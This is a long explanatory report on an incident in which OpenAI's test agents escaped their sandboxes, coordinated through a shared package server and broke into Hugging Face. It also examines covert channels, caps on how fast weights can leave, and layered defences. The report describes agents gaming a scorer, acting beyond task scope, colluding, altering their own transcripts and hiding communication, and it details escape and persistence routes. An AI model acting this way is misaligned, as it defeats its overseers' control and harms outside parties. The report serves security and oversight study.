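Outsiders have checked only some of this. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI announced a wider pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to internal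 models, code and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

OpenAI's policy was still in place on 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of containment: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It adds that the July breach showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

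### The dispute over full disconnection

After the July breach, several security specialists argued for physically disconnecting systems from networks, at least in the most dangerous tests. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that they think ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking skills. ZURB, a design company, reports that Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group, also called for air-gapped networks but expected that companies would not pay for them "until they're forced to".

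Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that air-gapping AI data centres would be worthwhile. He told Fortune that it would require stationing research teams at sites around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The same article describes a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of hearing that the company should simply disconnect its models. The engineer thought that outsiders underestimated the difficulty of sandboxing, but that the problem was tractable.

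Even partial isolation is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many workloads had to wait until engineers could move them to safer environments. Help Net Security reports that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models.

Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. Both companies have therefore accepted some loss of access during development, though neither restriction is an air gap. For finished products, Anthropic gives more weight to the drawbacks of withholding access. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic, says that the company's developers now routinely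 give Claude enough access to take down an internal service and are more productive as a result. The company would have rejected that level of access a year earlier.

Much of the disagreement disappears once training and testing are considered separately. Adler's objection is strongest for training, which can occupy many thousands of processors at several sites for months and needs constant attention from people elsewhere. Disconnection is easier for a hacking test, which can often run on a few machines for a few days. A small team could work beside the machines, load the software beforehand and take out only the results. Isolation also matters most for these tests, because developers run them with the models' safeguards switched off.

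Physical disconnection would have blocked both the internet path in Anthropic's tests, which depended on a misunderstanding about network settings, and the one on 20 September, which depended on a forwarding service. It would not help with a test that needs the live internet. A very large model may also need so much hardware that even a short test has to run in a data centre with outside connections.

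When isolation fails, it harms others as well as the company that paid for it. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore spend too little on isolation, even if it estimates the risks correctly. Infobae reports that California, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, argues that users, outside platforms and other organisations should not have to bear the cost of containing attacks by a developer's agents. The state alleges at least 80 losses of control at OpenAI, of which the company had publicly reported 27. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that the suit singles out one company for a problem that all major developers share.

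## Covert channels between isolated components

OpenAI's red-team agents passed test secrets between virtual machines using only a shared processor. The underlying problem is how to let a program use data without letting it pass the data on. Lampson (1973) named this the "confinement problem" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*.

### Lampson's three kinds of channel

In Lampson's example, a customer runs somebody else's program, which he calls a service, on private data, as when a company runs another firm's tax software on its payroll. Access controls can keep the software away from every other file, but it has to read the payroll to calculate the tax, and it might send the salary data to the other firm. The company can see if the tax is wrong, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

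Lampson divided the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. The last column of the table applies his terms to agents.

| Channel | What carries the information | Lampson's example | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | something one program writes and another reads | a temporary file | notes left on a shared package server |
| Legitimate | an output the program is supposed to produce | the bill for the service | the name lookups of 20 September |
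| Covert | an effect that nobody intended to carry information | the load on the machine | a shared processor cache |

The tax software's bill is a covert channel because the software's owner has to receive a copy. The software could charge £40.37 instead of £40.00, using the 37 to encode part of somebody's salary. A fixed format for bills can reduce the leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

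The strictest remedy Lampson considered was to forbid the confined program to call any other program. He thought this impractical, since even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. A milder rule lets the confined program call others, but any that the customer doesn't trust must be confined too. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

Lampson's rule for legitimate and covert channels, called masking, lets the customer decide everything the program puts into them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the software's owner could refuse the job if the price was wrong. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's visible effects match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources. A customer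 who could tolerate some leakage could use fewer by limiting the channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry in a given time.

### Covert channels and side channels

The sender and receiver cooperate in a covert channel, whereas a side channel leaks information without the sender's cooperation, as when a program's running time reveals something about the password it is checking. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* contrasts covert channels, which need "two willing parties", with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let attackers read other programs' data.

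The same hardware effect can serve as a side channel or a covert channel, so people often mix up the terms. OpenAI's statement, as ETV Bharat reproduces it, refers to "hardware side-channels for communication between agents". Strictly, these were covert channels, because both agents were trying to communicate.

Side channels and covert channels need different defences. A programmer can prevent some side channels, for example by writing a password checker so that it always takes the same time. This doesn't help against a covert channel, because a sender that wants to leak data can vary its behaviour on purpose. The sender's owner may be unaware of the leak, since an agent taken over by a prompt injection can cooperate with an attacker's program without its owner's knowledge.

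### Why sharing creates channels

If two programs share a resource, one program's use of it can change how quickly the other is served, how much of the resource is left or what state it is in. If one program can control such a change and the other can observe it, the first can use it to send the second a message.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that covert channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there may be no programming error to fix. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

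To remove all the channels between two programs, an operator has to remove everything they share. Suppose ten agents each need a processor for a tenth of the time. They could take turns on one or two processors, but complete separation would require ten, each idle 90 per cent of the time, as well as separate memory and storage. Alternatively, the operator could give each agent fixed turns on one processor, which would sit idle whenever an agent didn't need its turn. This would hide how busy each agent was, but it would waste processor time and the agents would still share any other resources they had in common. According to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), the more efficiently a system shares its resources, the greater the risk of covert channels.

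Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise another approach, which Steven Lipner considered in 1975. Each program would see an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity, so it couldn't measure delays that other programs caused. Lipner was unsure whether this was possible, because users can also tell the time outside the system. He concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

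### How long a secret takes to leave

The time needed to leak a secret through a covert channel is the secret's size in bits divided by the channel's capacity in bits per second. An encryption key is typically 256 bits long, while a large model's weights could plausibly take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Secret | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
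| 256-bit key | about 4 minutes | a quarter of a second | under a microsecond |
| 20-kilobyte document | 44 hours | under 3 minutes | under a millisecond |
| One-terabyte file | about 250,000 years | about 250 years | a little over 2 hours |

Slow covert channels can leak passwords, keys and access tokens. Over a day or two, they can also leak short documents, such as a description of an unpublished training method. They pose almost no threat to a full set of model weights.

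Noise makes a channel slower without necessarily closing it. If each bit has a probability *p* of arriving wrong, independently of the others, the capacity per bit sent is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.4, *C* is about 0.029. A sender that transmits one bit per second could reliably deliver a 256-bit key in roughly two and a half hours with an ideal error-correcting code. The capacity reaches zero only when *p* is 0.5, where the received bits are no better than random guesses. Lampson made the same point about the load on a machine, which can carry a message reliably however small its effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

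A short lifetime can protect an access token from a slow channel, because the token may expire before the last bit arrives. If the channel leaks 1 bit per second, a service would have to replace a 256-bit token about every four minutes. Replacing an encryption key helps less, since the old key still decrypts any files the attacker has already copied.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

Limiting how much data a covert channel can carry, an option Lampson described, suits model weights because they are so large. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed in 2024 that developers limit the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights.

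Capping outgoing traffic works best when the legitimate traffic is small compared with the weights. Suppose a service sends its users 10,000 tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, or 40 kilobytes per second, and the operator caps outgoing traffic at twice that rate. A thief would need 145 days to take a terabyte using the whole allowance, and users would notice that they had stopped getting answers. Using only the spare half would take 289 days.

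A service with a thousand times as many users sends a terabyte of ordinary text about every seven hours, so a cap on its total traffic gives little protection. Its operator would also have to set limits for each customer or server, and investigate any that stayed close to their limit.

The main benefit of the 80-kilobyte cap is time to respond. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could have copied out a terabyte in the time OpenAI needed to stop its training run on 20 September. Under the cap, the thief would have taken less than a gigabyte.

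A cap on the rate of outbound data has to cover every route out of the weight store, and the machines that enforce it must be outside the thief's control. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could steal them in a quarter of the time. The most serious weakness is that a small secret can give access to the weights. An administrator's credential might let a thief raise the cap, and someone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. Developers therefore have to protect the keys separately, even if the cap works perfectly.

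### What OpenAI's agents did

In tests that OpenAI reported in October 2026, researchers asked agents in separate virtual machines on one physical server to exchange synthetic secrets, made-up data that stand in for real secrets. The agents had no network link and no shared file they could write to, but they succeeded by using the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

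According to an account of OpenAI's tests, the agents used three other shared resources: a storage system, the processor time available in a shared container environment, and a store of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The agents included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and an internal model. They had documentation describing possible weaknesses in the infrastructure.

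In most of the tests, the researchers told the agents which channel to use or gave them an agreed protocol for turning signals into data. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to use. The Vanguard USA wrote that the agents found the cache technique "on their own", which is hard to reconcile with how much help they received in most of the tests. The results are good evidence that current models can operate such channels when asked, but much weaker evidence that an agent would discover one unprompted while working on something else.

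Experts can build fast cache channels. In 2017, Clémentine Maurice and colleagues made one between cloud virtual machines that was fast enough for a remote login session, according to Tom's Hardware. They reported more than 45 kilobytes per second on Amazon's cloud service. At that speed, a key would cross in under a millisecond and a terabyte would take about 257 days.

A covert channel between virtual machines on the same server only carries data from one to the other. To send that data out of the building, the receiving machine needs its own outside connection, where a cap on network traffic would still apply. The danger is that the channel connects two agents whose permissions are safe only while the agents are kept separate. For example, one agent might hold customer records but have no internet access, while the other can browse the web but holds no private data.

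A network monitor can't detect an exchange that never crosses the network. Engadget reports that OpenAI added checks to its monitoring systems to spot models trying to collaborate. In November, OpenAI said that its strongest models still test whether agents can communicate with others they are meant to be isolated from.

### Signals across an air gap

Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that even air-gapped computers could communicate if a sufficiently capable agent was involved. He cited research, which he called mostly academic, in which two neighbouring computers exchanged information through their temperature sensors. One computer's processor warms up, and the other detects the change.

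Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many ways for disconnected computers to send signals, including heat, light, sound and radio emissions. In their 2015 work on heat, the computers stood no more than 40 centimetres apart and exchanged between 1 and 8 bits per hour. At the higher rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 32 hours, and sending a terabyte would take more than 100 million years.

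This research generally assumes that the attacker already has code running on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. Getting the code in is often the harder part, and a program such as Stuxnet can then do its damage without sending anything out. A laboratory with an air-gapped computer therefore has more reason to worry about what people plug into it than about data leaking out through its heat. Moving the nearest connected computer to another room is a simple precaution against that kind of leak.

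The two conditions are easier to meet in data centres, where neighbouring machines are common and agents could be running on both. But those machines usually also have network connections, which are far faster than a covert channel if an agent can find a way to misuse them.

### Do covert channels matter in practice?

Covert channels are arguably of little practical concern, because attackers seldom need them. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that a malicious user who is cleared to see secret data can leak it without a covert channel. The thieves who stole the Drift tokens used ordinary connections, and so did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Pinheiro (2026), in *AI Covert Communication Channels*, also stresses that the physical mechanism behind OpenAI's result was already known, but he considers it significant that agents can now find and use such mechanisms.

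Covert channels matter more when many agents share machines. A human attacker has to place cooperating programs on both sides of a boundary, which takes work and risks discovery. An operator who runs hundreds of agents has already put capable programs on both sides, often copies of the same model. The agents may also try to communicate. Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service in July 2026.

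Those agents had a much easier channel than a processor cache, but closing the easy channels still leaves the slow ones. A slow channel is enough for coordination, because a useful tip can be very short. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, takes about 13 minutes to send at 1 bit per second. Having many agents makes less difference to the theft of weights, since even a thousand such channels in parallel would need about 250 years to move a terabyte.

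For most operators, shared services and outgoing connections deserve attention first, because they carry data faster than covert channels and agents have already misused them. Covert channels become a reasonable next concern where one agent holds keys or private data and another on the same server can connect to outside networks. Putting those two agents on different servers removes the hardware they share and costs much less than giving every agent its own machine.

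## How a breach spread from OpenAI's test environment to Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They took credentials, private data and source code. Some also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research systems.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must build a working exploit, then retrieve a hidden flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that it never meant to release. The research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, according to METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

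Published accounts date the attack differently. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' work on an outside machine from which they launched the attack. OpenAI's August report covers events from the spring onward and puts the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The dates and times below follow OpenAI's report and are in UTC.

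### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams divide an intrusion into stages, four of which matter here.

- Initial access: the attacker first runs code or uses an account inside the target system.
- Privilege escalation: the attacker gains more rights than the point of entry gave, such as an administrator's.
- Lateral movement: the attacker goes from one compromised system to others inside the same or a connected network.
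- Persistence: the attacker arranges a way to keep or regain access after a restart, a changed password or a repair, for instance by creating an extra account.

Attackers often repeat these stages. OpenAI's agents went through them once on the company's package server and again at Hugging Face, using what they gained at each boundary to cross the next.

### One server and one credential for many agents

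OpenAI's agents worked in separate containers, many of which had no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server had an internet connection for downloading packages, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled cache.

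These arrangements were meant to keep the agents off the internet and each run separate from the others. The separation between runs failed first, and the agents didn't need a software flaw to get past it. On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't obtain a file guessed that another agent might have it, and used the shared credential to leave a request on the package server. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun leaving their own.

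Agents could now build on one another's work, which helped some of them reach the internet through the server by 26 May. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

On the same day, other agents used the web cache to find six Hugging Face tokens that people had exposed publicly. They used tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there to relay their web requests. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July break-in, but the agents in July also relied on exposed tokens.

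On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took over the package server. A flaw in how the server renewed credentials let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Within 13 minutes they had created their own administrator account, which would keep working even if OpenAI withdrew the shared credential. Three days later they were running their own commands on the server.

Every workload that held the shared credential could exploit the flaw, although the credential didn't cause it. Separate credentials without write permission would have blocked the first notes and made it easier to trace an action to a particular run.

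### The alert of 27 June

The day after the takeover, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was also using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Heavy agent activity on the server continued for another week, until it put the server out of service late on 4 July. Responders were recovering the server when they first found the unauthorised account and the software the agents had installed.

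Monitoring detected the activity within a day of the takeover, but staff misjudged it. One likely reason is that network scanning is expected in a hacking test, although these agents were scanning OpenAI's network instead of their assigned targets. With a fixed rule to stop any run that leaves its target, the on-call staff would not have had to make that judgement.

OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert had reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

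### A rebuild that held for two days

OpenAI took the package server offline on 5 July and started a rebuilt one early the next morning. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the server with the known flaw and restricted the requests that agents could make. At first the repair seemed to work, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents reached a public bug-tracking site.

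The rebuild had dealt with the flaw and the accounts that OpenAI knew about. But the server still connected the sandboxes to the internet, so the agents needed only another flaw to get online through it. The agents also set up a new message board that day, using folder names instead of files to hold the messages. METR found that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented it just by removing extra permissions.

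OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the old message board and reach the internet through the server. The model had probably learned to look for both, which rebuilding a server could not undo.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained superuser rights in the virtual machine containing their sandbox. One of them tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got around those controls by going out through the package server.

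### Credentials exposed in public

Once the agents were online, they got past several logins using credentials that people had accidentally exposed.

The agents used an application that a customer had put on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application did not require a login, and on 9 July the agents gained superuser rights inside the customer's container. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI's network where they could send requests and run code. The same day, they found a leaked credential for an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and began keeping tools and stolen credentials there. After that, closing the package server would not have destroyed everything they had collected.

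On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed uploads and posted them on the message board. Every agent on the board could then upload data as a legitimate user. If the owners had made the tokens read-only, the agents could not have used them to upload data.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets its users upload. A worker has to open files from strangers, so it needs a boundary that stops a file's contents from controlling it. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker act as a confused deputy and return files from its own machine, including a production credential. Later that day, another dataset made a worker run an agent's commands.

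The workers belonged to clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers under shared management software. Each machine is called a node.

| Time | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | a worker's settings and credentials |
| 16:07 | the ability to run commands on one worker |
| 17:58 | the same ability on several workers, and cloud credentials from some of them |
| 19:32 | a private key for code repositories |
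| 20:18 | a key to the company's private network |
| shortly before midnight | a credential for the tool that manages access to the clusters |
| around midnight | a list of about 54 cluster destinations and an administrator's view of one cluster's contents |
| early on 12 July | a container with access to the underlying machine in another cluster |

The agents ran code on 41 workers in all. They went from running code on one worker to gaining administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* gives outside evidence that fits this timing. It describes two public repositories to which the agents uploaded material from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning.

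Each step was easier because the credentials on one machine also worked elsewhere. A worker's credential let an agent read the secret for the access-management tool, and that secret gave access to other clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes most of the spread after the first code execution to exposed service credentials. With narrower credentials, the agents would still have had 41 compromised workers but far fewer ways to spread further.

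The agents also left a small program on the workers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. This gave the operation some persistence, because one agent could use another's results without contacting the workers itself. A filter that blocked only unfamiliar destinations might have missed the traffic, since it went to Hugging Face's own service.

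On 12 July, the agents used the stolen network key to enrol their launchpad in Hugging Face's private network, which was meant to keep outsiders away from the company's code repositories. Enrolment gave the launchpad the same access as an insider, and the agents downloaded four private repositories.

The last recovered action came at 14:14 on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved between clusters over a weekend, so a slow response may have given them extra time.

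Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

### What held at Hugging Face

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to one node. It could read information about that node and the container group running there, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. Least privilege worked as intended here, but its protection was limited because other agents found broader credentials on the same kind of worker.

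The agents also failed to get their code released. On 13 July, they used a stolen key to change a private repository and open a draft pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main code. Nobody merged the change. OpenAI doesn't report who closed the request, so it may have been an agent rather than a reviewer. Opening the request still triggered an automatic test that ran the agents' code and contacted an outside address. Requiring approval before a merge does not help if an unapproved change can already run with permissions that an attacker can use.

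It is less clear what protected Hugging Face's production databases. Workers returned limited results from one database, and agents later took database credentials and mapped the database servers. OpenAI doesn't report whether network rules stopped the agents from logging in. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes OpenAI's first statement, from 21 July, as an admission that the models had accessed the production database. We can't safely count the databases among the boundaries that held.

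Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the company's investigators concluded that the agents accessed no customer content except ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also accessed a private 731-megabyte file for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, and rows from other private datasets. Either some of this material overlaps with the five datasets or the earlier count was too low.

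### The spread inside OpenAI

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach.

On 9 July, agents began trying to replace a container image, the packaged software from which a container starts. The package server kept copies of trusted images, which workloads fetched by name. The agents got the server to store their own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. The next container to use that name would have run the agents' code, which could have let them complete their task without solving it.

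OpenAI found no evidence that any workload requested the substituted image, but that was luck rather than the result of any boundary. Checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's contents as well as its name can protect a workload from such a substitution. Jing made a similar repair to his approval system.

On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code on the package server and steal its signing key. The server accepted any token signed with this key, so anyone with the key could create new administrator tokens at will. Revoking one token or deleting one administrator's account would not have locked them out.

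Six days later, agents running a different internal model found files that the earlier agents had left in the server's cache, which anyone on the network could read without logging in. The files included the encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. The later agents used them to create a new administrator token, which the server accepted. These files were enough to restore access, so the earlier agents did not need to leave a program running.

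The attack on 19 July went much further. Agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine running it, then moved through connected systems. They gained administrator rights on a cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. They also created public network entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

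On 20 July, while investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the agents' outside storage account and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), calls this exchange his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for that breach.

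### What a clean-up has to remove

The rebuild two weeks earlier was at most partly to blame for the return of administrator access on 19 July, because the agents stole the signing key a week after the rebuild and OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft. Both events show how access can survive a repair that looks complete.

| What can remain | Why an ordinary repair misses it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
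| A path through a shared service | a patch closes one flaw and leaves the connection | cutting the connection or removing the service |
| A stolen signing key | the thief can make new tokens after administrators revoke the old ones | a new key, with the old one no longer accepted |
| Tools and keys in a cache | they are stored among ordinary files | emptying the cache and refilling it from trusted sources |
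| Copies on outside services | they are beyond the reach of a local rebuild | replacing every credential the attacker could have read |
| Methods a model learned in training | they are in its weights | retiring or retraining the model |

An administrator can read the secrets on a system and change its files. If an attacker gains that access, responders have to assume that the attacker knows every secret there and may have altered any file. They should also remove the attacker before replacing the keys, because an attacker who is still inside can read the new ones.

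Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. From 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster and eventually removed the package server from the environment.

OpenAI also had to track down copies of the model. It reported that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. An organisation that doesn't know where its models are running can't be sure it has removed a compromised or misbehaving one.

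### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on the main board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside the scope of their task. In the model of spread described earlier, the probability of adoption was very high, so isolating the agents from one another would have done more good than hoping each would refuse. However, many of these agents had found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample.

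The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent others hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents with little chance of finishing their own tasks sometimes ran experiments that could end their runs so that others could learn from the results, which a lone agent could not have done however long it worked.

METR and OpenAI describe the motive somewhat differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that might reveal what it checked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched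 on any such check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. Their findings are still limited in scope for several reasons.

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents or the later compromise of OpenAI's systems.
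- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were also outside their remit.
- They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly, and depended on data that OpenAI supplied.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
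- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agent counts are probably close to correct, because they come from the board's stored contents and a broad search of the runs. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it relies more on an AI model's summaries of very long transcripts.

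### Why the breach happened

Commentators have blamed the sandbox's design, unknown software flaws, the way OpenAI trained and tested its models, and a new level of capability. All four contributed, but they explain different parts of the incident.

OpenAI's tasks and training best explain why the agents tried to get out. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had longer to work.

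Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had superuser rights, used them to change the time and received a reward. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model.

Better tasks and training would have reduced the number of attempts, perhaps greatly, but would not have strengthened the boundary. Some agents with solvable tasks also used the board, and an outside attacker's prompt injection could have given other agents a reason to attack the same server.

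The agents got through some checks by using flaws that nobody had reported, so OpenAI could not have patched them beforehand. But the agents found new flaws in the same server in June and again in July, so OpenAI could not safely assume that each flaw found would be the last. On 19 July they also used a publicly known Linux flaw, which OpenAI could have defended against.

The compromise of a single server had such serious consequences because of how the environment was designed. In many cases, the only permitted service was connected to the internet, shared by many agents and accessible with one credential, although OpenAI's first statement, quoted by ITPro, called the environment "highly isolated". The incident supports GitLab's warning about approved services. If the server had been unable to contact the internet, flaws in its software would still have let agents disturb one another's work,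 but the agents could not have used it to reach Hugging Face.

It is harder to judge how much new capabilities contributed. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and describes the abilities they showed as a critical shift. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* counters that every step in the attack used a technique security specialists had catalogued long before. Both companies have an interest in their interpretation. OpenAI's account makes its design mistakes look less important, and Akamai sells conventional security products.

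Akamai is right that stolen credentials and overly broad permissions are familiar problems with known remedies, but it gives too little weight to how the agents found the openings. They discovered several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product within weeks, shared their methods with hundreds of other agents and kept working when attempts failed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face and the launchpad led nowhere. Hugging Face told Fortune's readers that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test and how quickly it can replace one that fails.

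A network that relies on human attackers getting tired of probing it is less safe against agents. But the agents still needed connections and credentials that people had left available. OpenAI directly controlled the most important of these. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, its staff had the evidence they needed to act.

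## Layered defences and the assumption that they fail independently

OpenAI concluded from the breach that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. With this approach, called defence in depth, an attacker has to defeat more than one control to do harm. The argument for it is that every control fails sometimes, but several seldom fail together. If a sandbox, a network filter and a monitoring system each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

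Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten and always fail at the same time. All ten together then still fail one time in ten.

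### What one shared cause does to the figures

Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause is then present in one attack in 100. In the other 99, each layer fails nine times, which is a rate of 1 in 11. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that all three layers fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ ≈ 0.0107

or about one in 93. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, so adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps.

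| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers with the shared cause | 1 in 93 |
| Four layers with the shared cause | 1 in 99 |
| Three layers, with the shared cause half as common | 1 in 170 |
| Two layers with the shared cause, and a third that fails 3 times in 10 but independently | 1 in 183 |

In the last row, a mediocre layer adds more protection than a better one that shares the other layers' weakness. For the same reason, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* recommends that research often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated, even if they fail more often.

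A single administrator account can make several layers fail together if it can switch off the filter, delete the logs and log in to the machine that runs the sandbox. Giving each layer its own account doesn't help if someone with access to the company's cloud control panel can reset them all. Two products from one vendor may contain the same library, and therefore the same flaw. A shared mistaken assumption is harder to spot because it doesn't appear on any diagram. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the belief that the machines were offline made both the staff and the models less careful.

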